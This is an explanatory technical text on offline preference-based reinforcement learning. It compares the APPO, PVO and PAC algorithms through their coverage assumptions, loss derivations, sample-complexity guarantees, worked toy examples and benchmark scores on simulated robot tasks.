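Zhan and colleagues showed that $C_{TR}$ can be exponentially larger than $C_{ST}$. Suppose a task consists of 25 choices between two actions, the recorded policy picks at random each time, and the best policy always picks the first action. Each correct action occurs in half the recordings, so $C_{ST} = 2$. But the whole correct sequence occurs with probability one in $2^{25}$, so $C_{TR}$ is about 34 million. The number of labels in the guarantee grows with the square of $C_{TR}$.

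For this task, the bound is far too loose. The random recordings vary every choice independently, so if the reward at each step depends only on the time and the action, comparisons of whole sequences can reveal how much each choice contributes. Kang and Oh note that their proof also works with a coefficient based on errors instead of probabilities. In their 2026 version, this coefficient compares a candidate's error in return differences on the best policy's trajectories with its typical error on recorded pairs. In the task with 25 choices, the coefficient is at most $\sqrt{25/2}$, or about 3.5.

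Trajectory-level coverage matters more when recorded steps always occur in the same combinations. In the earlier stitching example, each step of trajectories A and B appears in half the data, but the two new combinations of those steps never appear. One combination earns 2 and the other earns 0, and the labels can't show which one earns more.

An exact solution of APPO's game would give a cautious policy in this example. Moving reward between the two steps of A or B doesn't change any recorded return, so the penalty stays at zero. The inner problem can therefore make either new combination look worthless, and the policy stays with A and B. This avoids the return of 0 that was possible with IQL, but also misses the return of 2.

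Zhan and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, stepwise coverage isn't enough even when the reward is a sum over steps, unless one makes further assumptions, for instance about the structure of the reward. Some settings don't require trajectory-level coverage, however. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* gives a guarantee for preferences that depends on stepwise coverage of the best policy and on two constants that describe how informative the choices are about returns.

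### How much pessimism

In the game, a larger $\lambda$ ties the value function more tightly to the reward model and so means less pessimism. The three routes show what it controls. Solving the game exactly, with returns limited to between 0 and 2, gives these policies:

| $\lambda$ | Main road | Side road | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 24.5% | 2% |
| 2 | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| 10 | 79% | 0% | 21% |
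| 100 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty is too weak to preserve even well-supported return differences. If the policy took the main road more often, lowering that road's return would improve the inner objective, even if thousands of comparisons supported that return. The policy therefore stays fairly close to the recorded mixture. At $\lambda = 100$, the penalty for changing the shortcut's return outweighs the improvement, so the value function keeps the reward model's estimate of 1.2 and pessimism has no effect.

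How large $\lambda$ must be to satisfy $\lambda > C_{TR}$ depends on which route is best. If the main road is best, $C_{TR}$ is about 2, and a $\lambda$ just above that gives a nearly ideal policy. If the shortcut is best, $C_{TR}$ is 100, and $\lambda$ must exceed 100. Choosing $\lambda$ therefore means deciding how rare a behaviour can be before one stops trusting the reward model about it. Nobody can calculate the right $\lambda$ from the data alone, because $C_{TR}$ depends on the best policy, which is unknown.

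In their practical version, Kang and Oh moved $\lambda$ to the other term, so a larger $\lambda$ means more pessimism. They set $\lambda$ to 0.03 in the main experiments, where APPO did about as well as IQL with a learned reward. When they varied $\lambda$, APPO learned successfully over a wide range, but careful tuning improved its performance and made training steadier. They didn't measure how closely the value function agreed with the reward model at each setting in this sweep.

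Kang and Oh saw it as an advantage that APPO had only one algorithmic hyperparameter, $\lambda$, while methods based on IQL had at least two. But other settings also affected training, which was more stable when the policy's learning rate was a tenth of the one they used for IQL and the target networks changed more slowly. In 2026, they reported that APPO's results varied a lot between runs and that it sometimes failed to learn a good policy even after tuning.

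### Disagreement on purpose

In the earlier methods, a gap between the induced reward and the reward model indicated a problem, but APPO creates such gaps deliberately. If a policy always takes the shortcut, a suitable $\lambda$ makes the value function rank the shortcut below both roads, even though the reward model ranks it first. McKinney and colleagues' two-room world could produce a similar disagreement by accident, when an agent never visited the corner that its reward model overrated.

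Among common trajectories, the value function's differences in return should stay close to the reward model's, so a large gap suggests a bad fit or too much pessimism. A gap that involves rare behaviour may be an intended effect of the objective. Even then, the pessimistic value isn't a better estimate of the true return, since the shortcut might really be worth 1.2.

The induced reward also changes each round, because each $f^t$ is pessimistic about a different policy. Comparing only the final value function with the reward model therefore can't reveal the rewards that shaped the earlier policies.

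Pessimism can also hide a bad reward model by keeping the policy close to good recorded behaviour. Kang and Oh therefore ran their main tests on datasets where agents trained with random or constant rewards can't learn the task.

### Optimism when the agent can explore

An online agent can find out whether the shortcut is any good by taking it, so it has reason to lean the other way. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that receive only a single score at the end of each trajectory, and then extended their algorithm to preferences. In each round, it chooses a value function $f$ and a reward function $R$ together:

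$$(f^{(t)},R^{(t)}) \in \arg\max_{f,R}\; \lambda f_1(s_1) - \mathcal L^{BE}(f;R) - \mathcal L^{RM}(R).$$

The last term measures how poorly $R$ fits the observed scores. The middle term, $\mathcal L^{BE}$, adds up the squared TD errors of $f$ with $R$ as the reward, after subtracting an estimate of the part that random transitions cause. This requires stepwise consistency, which is stricter than APPO's condition. But $R$ isn't frozen, so the value function and the reward can become optimistic together. The first term favours pairs of $f$ and $R$ that predict a high return, as measured by $f_1(s_1)$, the highest value of any action at the start. The agent acts greedily on $f^{(t)}$ and adds the results to its data.

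Chen and colleagues show that an agent that fits the reward first and is optimistic only about values can, in the worst case, keep collecting uninformative data and never learn a good policy. Trajectories A and B suggest how this might happen. If the fitted reward splits each return evenly, every combination of first and second steps appears to earn 1. The agent has already seen all the individual steps, so stepwise consistency rules out optimistic value estimates, and it could repeat A and B forever. With a joint fit, the algorithm can choose a division of reward that makes a new combination appear to earn 2. If the agent tries it and gets 0, the result reveals the correct division and makes the other combination the obvious next choice. APPO can't run this experiment, so it resolves the same ambiguity pessimistically.

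For preferences, the algorithm replaces the loss on scores with the logistic loss on comparisons, and the optimistic term becomes

$$\lambda\big[f_1(s_1) - \hat V^{\text{ref}}_R\big],$$

where $\hat V^{\text{ref}}_R$ is the average return, under $R$, of trajectories from a fixed reference policy. Without this correction, adding 0.3 to every reward in a two-step task would raise $f_1(s_1)$ by 0.6 without affecting how well $R$ fits the comparisons or $f$ fits $R$. Optimism would then favour the highest reward level allowed, whatever the labels showed. With the correction, $\hat V^{\text{ref}}_R$ also rises by 0.6 and the change has no effect. Subtracting $V^\mu$ does the same job in APPO. The correction removes only this kind of overestimation, and the algorithm remains deliberately optimistic about how much better than the reference policy an uncertain behaviour might be.

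The number of trajectories needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for both kinds of feedback. It also depends on coverability, the best stepwise coverage of all candidate policies that any single data distribution could provide. Coverability is a property of the environment, so the guarantee doesn't require an existing dataset with good coverage. However, the result requires fairly rich classes of candidate functions, and the joint optimisation is computationally inefficient. Chen and colleagues also construct two-step tasks in which an agent that sees a reward at each step learns quickly, while one that sees only final scores needs a number of trajectories exponential in the number of reward parameters. Coverability can't be small in these tasks if the candidate classes are of moderate size.

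When transitions are deterministic, Chen and colleagues can drop the separate reward function. They sum the rewards that $f$ induces along a trajectory, taking the value of the next state to be the maximum of $f$ over actions, and fit the total to the observed score by squared error. The value function then has to match only whole returns, and the algorithm no longer needs the inner optimisation that made the general version so computationally demanding.

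## PVO: the value alignment loss and its guarantee

APPO alternates between training a policy and training a pessimistic value function. In 2026, Kang and Oh proposed a simpler method, Preference-based Value Optimization (PVO), which uses neither pessimism nor alternating training. PVO fits one value function so that its differences in return match the reward model's, and the agent then takes the action with the highest value.

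### Deriving the loss

The maximum-likelihood guarantee for a reward model limits its mean squared error in return differences, for pairs of trajectories drawn in the same way as the data. Kang and Oh apply the same measure of error to any candidate value function $f$, with its induced reward $r_f$ in place of $\hat r$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_f(\tau^0)-r_f(\tau^1)-r^\star(\tau^0)+r^\star(\tau^1)\big)^2\Big].$$

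If this quantity is small, $f$ implies nearly the right difference in return for a typical recorded pair. Nobody knows $r^\star$, so PVO uses the fitted $\hat r$ instead and sums over $N$ recorded pairs. The result is the value alignment loss:

$$L_{VA}(f) = \sum_{n=1}^N \big(r_f(\tau^{n,0})-r_f(\tau^{n,1})-\hat r(\tau^{n,0})+\hat r(\tau^{n,1})\big)^2.$$

These pairs don't need labels, because $\hat r$ supplies the target. The loss resembles APPO's penalty, which takes the absolute value of the same kind of gap. But APPO's induced reward subtracts the next state's value under the current policy, so it changes whenever the policy does. PVO's value-type induced reward instead subtracts the next state's highest value, $V_f(s')$, which depends only on $f$, so PVO doesn't need a separate policy while it fits the value function.

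Let $e(s,a)$ be the difference between the induced reward and the reward model at one step:

$$e(s,a) = r_f(s,a) - \hat r(s,a) = f(s,a) - \hat r(s,a) - \mathbb{E}[V_f(s')].$$

This is the Bellman error of $f$, or the expected TD error with its sign reversed. The loss then becomes

$$L_{VA}(f) = \sum_{n=1}^N \Big(\sum_h e(s^{n,0}_h,a^{n,0}_h) - \sum_h e(s^{n,1}_h,a^{n,1}_h)\Big)^2.$$

The TD loss squares the error at each step. The value alignment loss takes a pair of trajectories, adds up the errors along each one, and squares the difference between the two totals. If trajectories are paired at random, the expected squared difference is twice the variance of the total error. The loss is zero whenever all trajectories have the same total error, regardless of its size or how it is spread over the steps.

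### The algorithm

PVO has three stages:

1. Fit the reward model $\hat r$ to the labelled pairs, and fit a model of the transitions, $\hat P$, to the recorded steps. Both fits use maximum likelihood.
2. Find the $f$ that minimises the value alignment loss on the unlabelled pairs, using $\hat P$ to compute the expected value of the next state.
3. Return the greedy policy for $f$.

The second stage is an unconstrained minimisation, so one can attempt it with a neural network and gradient descent. In practice, Kang and Oh start from Implicit Q-learning (IQL) and change only the loss for $Q$. A separate network for $V$ still learns an expectile of $Q$ over the recorded actions, and advantage-weighted regression still produces the policy. For segments of $L$ steps, the new loss is

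$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_{Q,V}(\sigma^0)-r_{Q,V}(\sigma^1)-\hat r(\sigma^0)+\hat r(\sigma^1)\big)^2\Big], \qquad r_{Q,V}(\sigma)=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(Q(s_l,a_l)-\gamma V(s_{l+1})\big).$$

This version replaces the expectation with the value of the recorded next state, $V(s_{l+1})$, so it needs no transition model. It has the same hyperparameters as IQL, and the experiments use an expectile of 0.7, a discount factor of 0.99 and $\beta = 10$. APPO adds a weight for its pessimism, and Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) adds one for its regulariser.

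The two-step task shows how the loss corrects a value function. Left should earn 0.2 and then 0.8, and Right 0.5 and then 0, but the estimate for the state after Left is stuck at 0.1. With no discounting, the induced difference between Left and Right is −0.2 instead of +0.5, a gap of −0.7. The gradient has the same size for all four $Q$-values. It raises both values along Left and lowers both along Right. Suppose each round changes $Q$ just enough to close the gap while $V$ stays fixed, and $V$ then catches up with $Q$:

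| Round | $Q(\text{Left})$ | Value after Left | $Q(\text{Right})$ | Value after Right | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.70 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.275 | 0.325 | −0.175 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.24 | −0.26 | −0.175 |
| Limit | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.35 | 0 |

The greedy policy goes Left after one round. A TD update at the first step would have changed nothing in that round, because the TD error there is zero until the later value rises. But each of the four final values is 0.35 too low to match the reward model, so only the differences between them are correct, including the 0.5 between Left and Right.

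### When errors cancel

In the earlier case where $Q(\text{Left})$ is 1.0 and the value after Left is 0.3, the stepwise errors along Left are +0.5 and −0.5. Their squares add up to 0.5, but the value alignment loss is zero because the errors along Left add up to zero and there are no errors along Right.

This cancellation is harmless. The value of the middle state is too low by 0.5, which raises the induced reward before that state by 0.5 and lowers the one after it by 0.5. More generally, if $f$ is off by $\Phi(s)$ in each state, whatever the action, and transitions are deterministic, the error at each step is $\Phi(s)-\Phi(s')$. Over a whole trajectory these errors add up to $\Phi$ at the starting state, which is the same for every trajectory from that state, so the loss is zero. The advantages are also correct, so the greedy policy is optimal for the reward model.

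Cancellation can do harm when the errors depend on the action. The earlier trajectories A and B start in the same state and pass through the same middle state. Suppose this time that the reward model is exactly right. A value function could assign 1 to A's first action and 2 to B's, and in the middle state assign 1 to A's second action and 0 to B's.

| | Reward model | Induced reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
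| A, first step | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A, second step | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| B, first step | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| B, second step | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Both trajectories have an induced return of 1, so the value alignment loss is zero. The greedy policy starts like B and finishes like A, so under a correct reward model it earns a return of 0 when 2 was available. The stepwise squared loss is 4, and a learner that reduced it to zero would find the best policy.

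In the earlier example, the reward model put the rewards on the wrong steps. TD learning takes its division of credit from the reward model, so it would copy that mistake and learn the worst policy. The value alignment loss fits every division equally well, so with only A and B to compare, PVO's division depends on the value network's starting weights and architecture. The labels here give no evidence for preferring either source.

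More varied recordings rule out more value functions. If the dataset also contained a trajectory that started like A and finished like B, the faulty value function would give it an induced return of 0, and the correct reward model would give it 2. Pairing it with A would then add $(0-1-2+1)^2 = 4$ to the loss. Short segments cut from many places in long trajectories also help, because errors that cancel over one segment often don't cancel over another.

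### Start values, end values and the level

Without discounting or randomness, the induced return of a whole trajectory is the value of its starting state plus the sum of the advantages, $A_f(s,a) = f(s,a) - V_f(s)$. Kang and Oh don't use this rearrangement, but it makes clear what the loss measures on a segment, where the value of the end state is also subtracted:

$$r_f(\sigma)=V_f(s_1)-V_f(s_{L+1})+\sum_{l=1}^{L}A_f(s_l,a_l).$$

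The first two terms give the reward that the best play would collect between the segment's start and end states, according to $f$, if it could reach that end state without loss. The advantages then subtract the reward lost to any mistakes. Values of states in the middle of the segment matter only through the advantages. The error of 0.5 in the state after Left therefore had no effect, because that state had only one action and its advantage was zero.

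The formula also shows that the loss doesn't determine the overall level of the values. Adding a constant $c$ to every $Q$ and $V$ leaves the advantages unchanged, and without discounting, $c$ cancels between the start and end values. With discounting, the induced reward at each step rises by $(1-\gamma)c$, so the induced return of a segment of length $L$ rises by $L(1-\gamma)c$. For 25 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is $0.25c$. If both segments in a pair have the same length, their returns rise by the same amount and the loss doesn't change.

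IPL has the same ambiguity and needs a regulariser to stop $Q$ from drifting upwards. PVO has no regulariser. Its gradient raises $Q$ along one segment and lowers it by the same total amount along the other. In a table with a separate entry for each state and action, the sum of the entries therefore never changes, and the starting values set the overall level of $Q$. In a neural network, the increases and decreases cancel only approximately because the same weights affect many values.

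An arbitrary level doesn't affect the policy directly, because both the greedy choice and advantage-weighted regression depend only on comparisons within a state. But it does matter if the agent can end an episode early. The value after the end is zero by definition, so if all other values are too high by $c$, ending the episode looks worse than it should by about $c$. This excess would show up in a pair where only one segment reaches the end, because adding $c$ would change the two induced returns by different amounts. Even so, the loss would only match the level of the values to that of the reward model, which may itself be arbitrary.

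### The guarantee

PVO's main theorem concerns whole trajectories of $H$ steps without discounting. It assumes that a single policy $\mu$ produced all the recordings and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or a similar one. The candidate reward functions and transition models must include the true ones. The candidate value functions, $\mathcal F$, must include the true $Q$-function of every policy and take values between $-V_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$.

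The last condition is about coverage. Let $\Delta_f$ be the error in a return difference:

$$\Delta_f(\tau^0,\tau^1)=r_f(\tau^0)-r_f(\tau^1)-r^\star(\tau^0)+r^\star(\tau^1).$$

The uniform concentrability coefficient is

$$C_\mu(\mathcal F)=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi_{\mathcal F}}\;\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\frac{\big|\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0\sim\pi,\,\tau^1\sim\mu}[\Delta_f(\tau^0,\tau^1)]\big|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0,\tau^1\sim\mu}[\Delta_f(\tau^0,\tau^1)^2]}},$$

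where $\Pi_{\mathcal F}$ is the set of greedy policies for the candidates in $\mathcal F$. The denominator is the typical error of $f$ on recorded pairs. The numerator is its average error when a trajectory from some other policy replaces one of the recorded ones. A small coefficient means that a value function can't be accurate on the data but badly wrong about a policy the learner might choose.

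Under these conditions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, PVO finds a policy whose true return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best if the numbers of labelled and unlabelled pairs are of order

$$M=\frac{C_\mu(\mathcal F)^2\,\kappa^2\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad N=\frac{C_\mu(\mathcal F)^2\,V_{\max}^2H^2\big(\log(H|\mathcal P|/\delta)+\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)\big)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

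As before, $\kappa$ grows where the logistic curve is flat, and $|\mathcal R|$, $|\mathcal P|$ and $|\mathcal F|$ count the candidates. Halving $\varepsilon$ requires four times as much data of each kind. Kang and Oh call this rate optimal. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* supports this claim for the labelled pairs. It shows that with $M$ labelled pairs, any method's shortfall can be of order $\sqrt{(C-1)/M}$ in the worst case, where $C$ is an upper limit on the trajectory-level coverage coefficient. The number of labels therefore has to grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

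The proof has three steps. The first uses the fact that the greedy policy $\hat\pi$ for the fitted value function $\hat f$ is the best policy for the induced reward $r_{\hat f}$. The true best policy $\pi^\star$ therefore can't do better than $\hat\pi$ under $r_{\hat f}$, and it follows that

$$V^{\pi^\star}-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\big(V^{\pi^\star}-V^{\pi^\star}_{r_{\hat f}}\big)+\big(V^{\hat\pi}_{r_{\hat f}}-V^{\hat\pi}\big).$$

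Here $V^\pi$ is the true return of $\pi$, and $V^\pi_{r_{\hat f}}$ is its return under the induced reward. The first bracket is how much the induced reward undervalues the best policy, and the second is how much it overvalues the learned one.

The second step is to add the error for the recorded policy $\mu$ to one bracket and subtract it from the other. Each bracket then becomes the average error in the return difference between a trajectory of $\pi^\star$ or $\hat\pi$ and a recorded trajectory. By the definition of coverage, each bracket is at most $C_\mu(\mathcal F)$ times the typical error of $\hat f$ on recorded pairs.

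The last step bounds that typical error. The candidates include $Q^\star$, the true $Q$-function of the best policy, whose induced reward is exactly $r^\star$. Its value alignment loss therefore reflects only the errors of the reward model and the transition model. Since $\hat f$ minimises the loss, its loss is at most that of $Q^\star$. The proof bounds the mean squared error of $\hat f$ by 26 times that of the reward model, plus terms that shrink as $1/N$. This step compares $\hat f$ only with $Q^\star$, so the argument doesn't use the assumption that $\mathcal F$ contains the $Q$-functions of all other policies.

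In their slides, Kang and Oh say that standard TD learning fails to give a bound of this kind, but their proof suggests that this claim is too strong. A value function with no Bellman error for $\hat r$ at any step has zero value alignment loss, so if the candidates include one, it is a minimiser and the theorem applies to it too. The TD and value alignment losses can lead to different results when no candidate fits $\hat r$ exactly, or when several candidates have zero value alignment loss but different stepwise errors.

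*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* proves a bound for OPAC, a method that uses the squared Bellman error throughout. OPAC fits the reward and a pessimistic value function together. It needs on the order of $H^4C_{sa}/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, up to constants that depend on the preference model, where $C_{sa}$ is the stepwise coverage of the best policy. It also needs an extra assumption called completeness, which means that applying the Bellman equation to any candidate value function, with any candidate reward and policy, gives a function close to a candidate value function.

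### Covering every policy or only the best one

PVO needs uniform coverage because the second bracket in the proof contains $\hat\pi$, which could be the greedy policy for any candidate. An overestimate of some rare behaviour could make that behaviour the learned policy, and PVO has no pessimism to prevent this. APPO's guarantee requires the data to cover only the best policy.

The delivery robot with three routes illustrates the difference. It took the main road and the side road in 49.5% of recordings each and the shortcut in 1%. If a value function can be wrong about each route separately, a policy that always takes one route has a coefficient of $\sqrt{(1-p)/(2p)}$, where $p$ is the fraction of recordings that take that route. The coefficient is about 0.7 for the main road and 7.0 for the shortcut. If the main road is best, a condition on the best policy alone would use 0.7, but the uniform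 condition uses 7.0. The bound on the number of labels grows with the square of the coefficient, so the uniform condition makes it about 97 times larger. With too few labels, the reward model may rate the shortcut at 1.2 even though it is worth less than the main road, and exact PVO would then always take the shortcut.

Uniform coverage is no harder to achieve than coverage of the best policy if the recordings are varied enough. In the task with 25 independent choices between two actions, random recordings cover every fixed sequence of actions equally well, so the coefficient of about 3.5 for the best policy applies to all the others too.

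### PAC: adding pessimism back

Kang and Oh also combined the value alignment loss with APPO's alternation between a policy and a value function. They call the result Preference-based Actor-Critic (PAC). In round $t$, it solves

$$f^t\in\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\lambda\Big(f(s_1,\pi^t)-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \hat r^{\pi^t}_f(\tau^{n,0})\Big)+L_{VA}\big(\hat r^{\pi^t}_f,\hat r\big),$$

where $f(s_1,\pi^t)$ averages $f$ over the policy's actions and $\hat r^{\pi^t}_f$ is the policy-type induced reward, computed with the fitted transition model. The term in large brackets is the return of the current policy minus the average return of the recordings, both under the induced reward. Minimising it makes the value function pessimistic about the policy, as in APPO. The policy update and the final mixture of policies are also the same as in APPO.

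PAC's guarantee requires the same assumptions about the candidate functions, but it requires coverage only of the best policy's trajectories. The number of rounds must grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and is a factor in the bound on unlabelled pairs, so that bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. Because the squared loss requires a different argument, the bound also contains the square of the coverage coefficient, unlike APPO's bound on unlabelled data.

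The table compares PAC with the other methods and with FREEHAND, the algorithm in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that searches for the worst plausible reward and transitions.

| Method | Policies the data must cover | Labelled pairs | Unlabelled pairs | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREEHAND | Best policy | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | Intractable search over confidence sets |
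| APPO | Best policy | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | Policy and value in turns |
| PAC | Best policy | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | Policy and value in turns |
| PVO | All greedy policies | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | One value function |

PVO has a better rate than APPO, and so needs less unlabelled data, because it fits only one value function and its analysis doesn't have to allow for every possible sequence of them. The squared loss doesn't explain the difference, since PAC uses it too and has no better guarantee than APPO. Kang and Oh present PAC as evidence that the value alignment loss can serve both kinds of algorithm.

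### From the theorem to neural networks

The practical version of PVO differs from the theorem in several ways. It compares segments instead of whole episodes from a common starting state. This makes the value alignment loss stricter in one respect, because shorter segments leave less room for errors to cancel. With single-step segments, the loss would be the squared difference between two TD errors, so it would be zero for every pair only if the TD error were the same everywhere. The theorem doesn't show which segment length is best, because it covers only full episodes.

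Discounting makes the cancellation slightly incomplete. In the two-step task with $\gamma = 0.99$, the correct $Q(\text{Left})$ is 0.992. If the value after Left is again too low by 0.5, the stepwise errors are +0.495 and −0.5. Their sum is −0.005, so the value alignment loss is 0.000025 instead of zero. This loss pulls the value after Left towards the correct one, but much more weakly than the stepwise loss, which is about 0.5.

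The $V$ network learns an expectile of $Q$ over the recorded actions, whereas the theorem uses the maximum over all actions. The first step of the proof relies on that maximum and on a greedy policy. Advantage-weighted regression doesn't produce a greedy policy, but it imitates recorded actions, which may make the practical version safer than the theorem implies. If $Q$ exactly matches the reward model's returns for the three routes and $\beta = 10$, the policy takes the shortcut about 13% of the time and the main road 86%, while the exact algorithm would always take the shortcut.

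The theorem also assumes that a single policy $\mu$ made all the recordings and chose each action based only on the current state and step. If such a policy sometimes takes either action at the start and either action in the middle state, it will eventually produce all four combinations, so it couldn't have produced a dataset with only trajectories A and B. But many of the datasets in Kang and Oh's experiments come from the replay buffers of agents in training, and the rest mix expert, random and half-random behaviour. In data from many policies, the first action can indicate which policy was acting, and therefore what it did later. Some combinations of actions may then be rare or missing even if each action is common.

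Leaving out the transition model is another departure from PVO's theorem. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proved that good coverage and a set of candidate value functions that includes the right one aren't enough for efficient offline learning in general. PVO's theorem doesn't contradict this, because it also assumes a set of candidate transition models that includes the true one, and it measures coverage over pairs of trajectories. Without the transition model, the first of these differences is gone. The 2021 study left open whether its negative result also holds when the data consist of whole trajectories, as PVO's do, rather than separate steps.

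Using the recorded next state can also bias the loss when transitions are random. Suppose an action earns no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a lucky state, where the next step earns 2, or an unlucky state, where it earns 0. There are no further choices. The correct values are 1 for the action, 2 for the lucky state and 0 for the unlucky one. The reward model is correct, so it scores a recording that reaches the lucky state 2 higher than one that reaches the unlucky state.

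| | Lucky recording | Unlucky recording | Loss for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induced rewards, expected next value | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Induced rewards, recorded next value | −1, 2 | 1, 0 | 4 |

With the expected next value, which is 1, the induced returns differ by 2, as they should. With the recorded next value, both induced returns are 1, and the loss is 4 even though every value is right. Changing the values of the two states doesn't lower the loss, because they drop out of the induced return whenever $V$ equals $Q$. In each update, though, $V$ stays fixed while $Q$ changes, so the gradient raises $Q$ in the lucky state and lowers it in the unlucky one. Once $V$ equals $Q$ again, the loss returns to 4 and the next update repeats the change, so with only these recordings the two values would move apart forever.

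Longer recordings would limit this, since segments that start in the lucky or unlucky state tie that state's value to the rewards that follow. But if the agent can choose among several actions in those states, the loss can also fall because $Q$ gives a high advantage to whatever action happened to follow the luck. Ordinary TD learning with a fixed $V$ doesn't have this problem, because $Q$ for the first action settles at the average over the two next states.

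OPAC also uses recorded next states inside a square, but it corrects for them. For each step $h$, its Bellman loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(f_h(s_h,a_h)-y_h)^2\big]-\min_{g\in\mathcal F_h}\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(g(s_h,a_h)-y_h)^2\big],$$

where $y_h$ is the candidate reward plus the value of the recorded next state. The second term fits another function, $g$, to the same noisy targets. Whatever error remains after the best fit is mostly due to random transitions, so subtracting it leaves the part for which $f$ is responsible. The practical PVO loss has no such correction. Kang and Oh did test a version with a learned transition model, which performed about as well as the one with recorded next states, but their simulated robots move almost deterministically, and the bias would be small there in any case.

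## PVO and its rivals on simulated control tasks

Kang and Oh compared Preference-based Value Optimization (PVO) with five other methods on simulated robots. In the Meta-World tasks, a robot arm closes a box, turns a dial or presses a button, and the score is the percentage of attempts that succeed. In the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), simulated bodies walk or run, and the score is the return under the true reward. Every method learned offline from recorded steps and from 500 or 1,000 comparisons between 25-step segments. The scores are averages over five runs.

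A script, not a person, labelled these data by adding up the true rewards in each segment and choosing the higher total. Under the protocol that Kang and Oh described in 2025 and followed again in 2026, two totals count as a tie if they are within 12.5 of each other, an average of half a point per step. Because the labels contain no mistakes, the tests cover reward errors caused by having few labels but not those caused by wrong labels. Error-free labels also depart from the Bradley–Terry model that PVO's theorem assumes.

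The recordings came from two kinds of dataset, "medium-replay" and "medium-expert". *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) made the medium-replay datasets by saving the replay buffers of soft actor–critic agents. The Meta-World agents succeeded about half the time. Kang and Oh generated the medium-expert datasets with code from Hejna and Sadigh. Most of these contain 600 trajectories: 50 from an expert at the task, 50 from experts at variants of it, 100 from experts at other tasks, 200 from a policy that acts at random and 200 from one that takes the expert's action half the time.

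### Success with the wrong rewards

Choi and colleagues built new datasets because offline agents can do well on some older ones without a meaningful reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on recordings of Hopper, the simulated hopping robot also used to test Inverse Preference Learning (IPL). Before training, they replaced every reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. These agents often did much better than the policy that produced the data, and some beat agents trained on the true reward. They found the same effect with several algorithms, including Implicit Q-learning (IQL), on dozens of datasets.

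They explain it by a combination of pessimism and biased data. Offline algorithms avoid actions whose consequences the data don't show, so the agent tends to stay in situations like the recorded ones for as long as it can. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r}(s_1) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_{c}(s_1) \le 0,$$

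where $\tilde r$ is whatever reward the agent receives, and $c$ is 1 for a combination of state and action that is missing from the data and 0 otherwise. The constraint allows only policies that stay within the data. If all of those are nearly optimal under the true reward, $\tilde r$ hardly matters.

Recordings often have this bias because people stop a robot that is failing or record only competent operators. Li and colleagues illustrate the effect with a grid world in which the agent should reach a key and avoid lava. A recording ended as soon as the agent touched lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there, so the longest recordings were those that reached the key. A pessimistic learner treats a recording that ends early as if it had the lowest possible return, so it preferred the long recordings and went to the key under all three wrong rewards. An agent that only copied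 the data failed.

On such a dataset, the agent could succeed even if the reward model and the value function were both badly wrong. This may partly explain why a learned reward model beat the true rewards on the Hopper expert data in Hejna and Sadigh's tests. Kang and Oh chose datasets where, they report, agents can't learn the task from random or constant rewards. Using a particular simulator doesn't guarantee this, since Li and colleagues also saw agents succeed with wrong rewards on Meta-World data. They recommend training every algorithm on wrong rewards too and comparing the scores. Doing this for each medium-expert dataset would show, for example, how much of IQL's 99% success rate on the sweep task depends on the learned reward.

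### Average scores

The Meta-World columns below show success rates averaged over eight tasks and both numbers of labels. The DMControl column shows returns averaged in the same way over three tasks. DPPO trains a policy directly on preferences, without a reward model.

| Method | Meta-World, medium-replay (%) | Meta-World, medium-expert (%) | DMControl (return) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVO | 67.63 | 70.53 | 508.67 |
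| IQL with a reward model | 56.31 | 62.81 | 484.24 |
| APPO | 55.01 | 24.17 | 336.69 |
| Preference Transformer | 39.78 | – | – |
| IPL | 26.86 | – | – |
| DPPO | 15.47 | – | – |

PVO has the highest average in every column. On the Meta-World data, it leads IQL by 11.3 and 7.7 points. The published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 2 points for each lead, so the leads are too large to attribute to random seeds. This calculation treats the eight tasks as fixed, and a different set of tasks could produce a different lead.

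The bottom three rows are less informative because Kang and Oh copied those scores from Choi and colleagues without retuning the methods. IPL's score is also surprisingly low. IPL opened a drawer 19% of the time with 500 labels and 29% with 1,000. In Hejna and Sadigh's own tests, even a tiny IPL network reached 99.5% with 2,000 labels. They used different recordings, so IPL may depend heavily on how much competent behaviour the data contain.

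IQL trained on the true rewards averaged 86.1% on the medium-replay tasks, based on scores that Kang and Oh quoted in 2025. Replacing the true rewards with a learned reward model therefore lowers IQL's average by about 30 points, and PVO recovers 11 of them. Much of the remaining shortfall probably comes from errors in the reward model, which a better value loss can't correct.

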